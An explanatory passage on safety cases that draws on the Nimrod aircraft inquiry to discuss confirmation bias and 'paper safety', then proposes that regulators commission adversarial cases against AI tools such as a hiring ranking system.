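The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case for the Nimrod aircraft would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, and they treated their task as documenting this. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

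Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, has argued that safety cases encourage this bias because their writers set out to show that a system is safe, rather than to discover how it could kill someone. Haddon-Cave suggested calling them "risk cases" to change that aim, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI companies and thinks they should focus on collecting evidence about risk.

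Feakins and colleagues reply that a bad safety case is "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. A proper one is developed during the search for hazards, and its writers record what they found, what they changed and what risk remains. This is a fair defence of the method, since the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case skipped much of the work it requires. But a company that needs approval will always have an incentive to present a favourable case.

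A regulator could counter this by having someone else write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. For the ranking tool, that could be an equality body or a trade union with access to the provider's test results. The regulator should be especially suspicious if the provider cites years of use without complaints. Rejected applicants seldom learn enough to complain, so this is weaker evidence than the Nimrod's thirty-year record of flights that ended safely.
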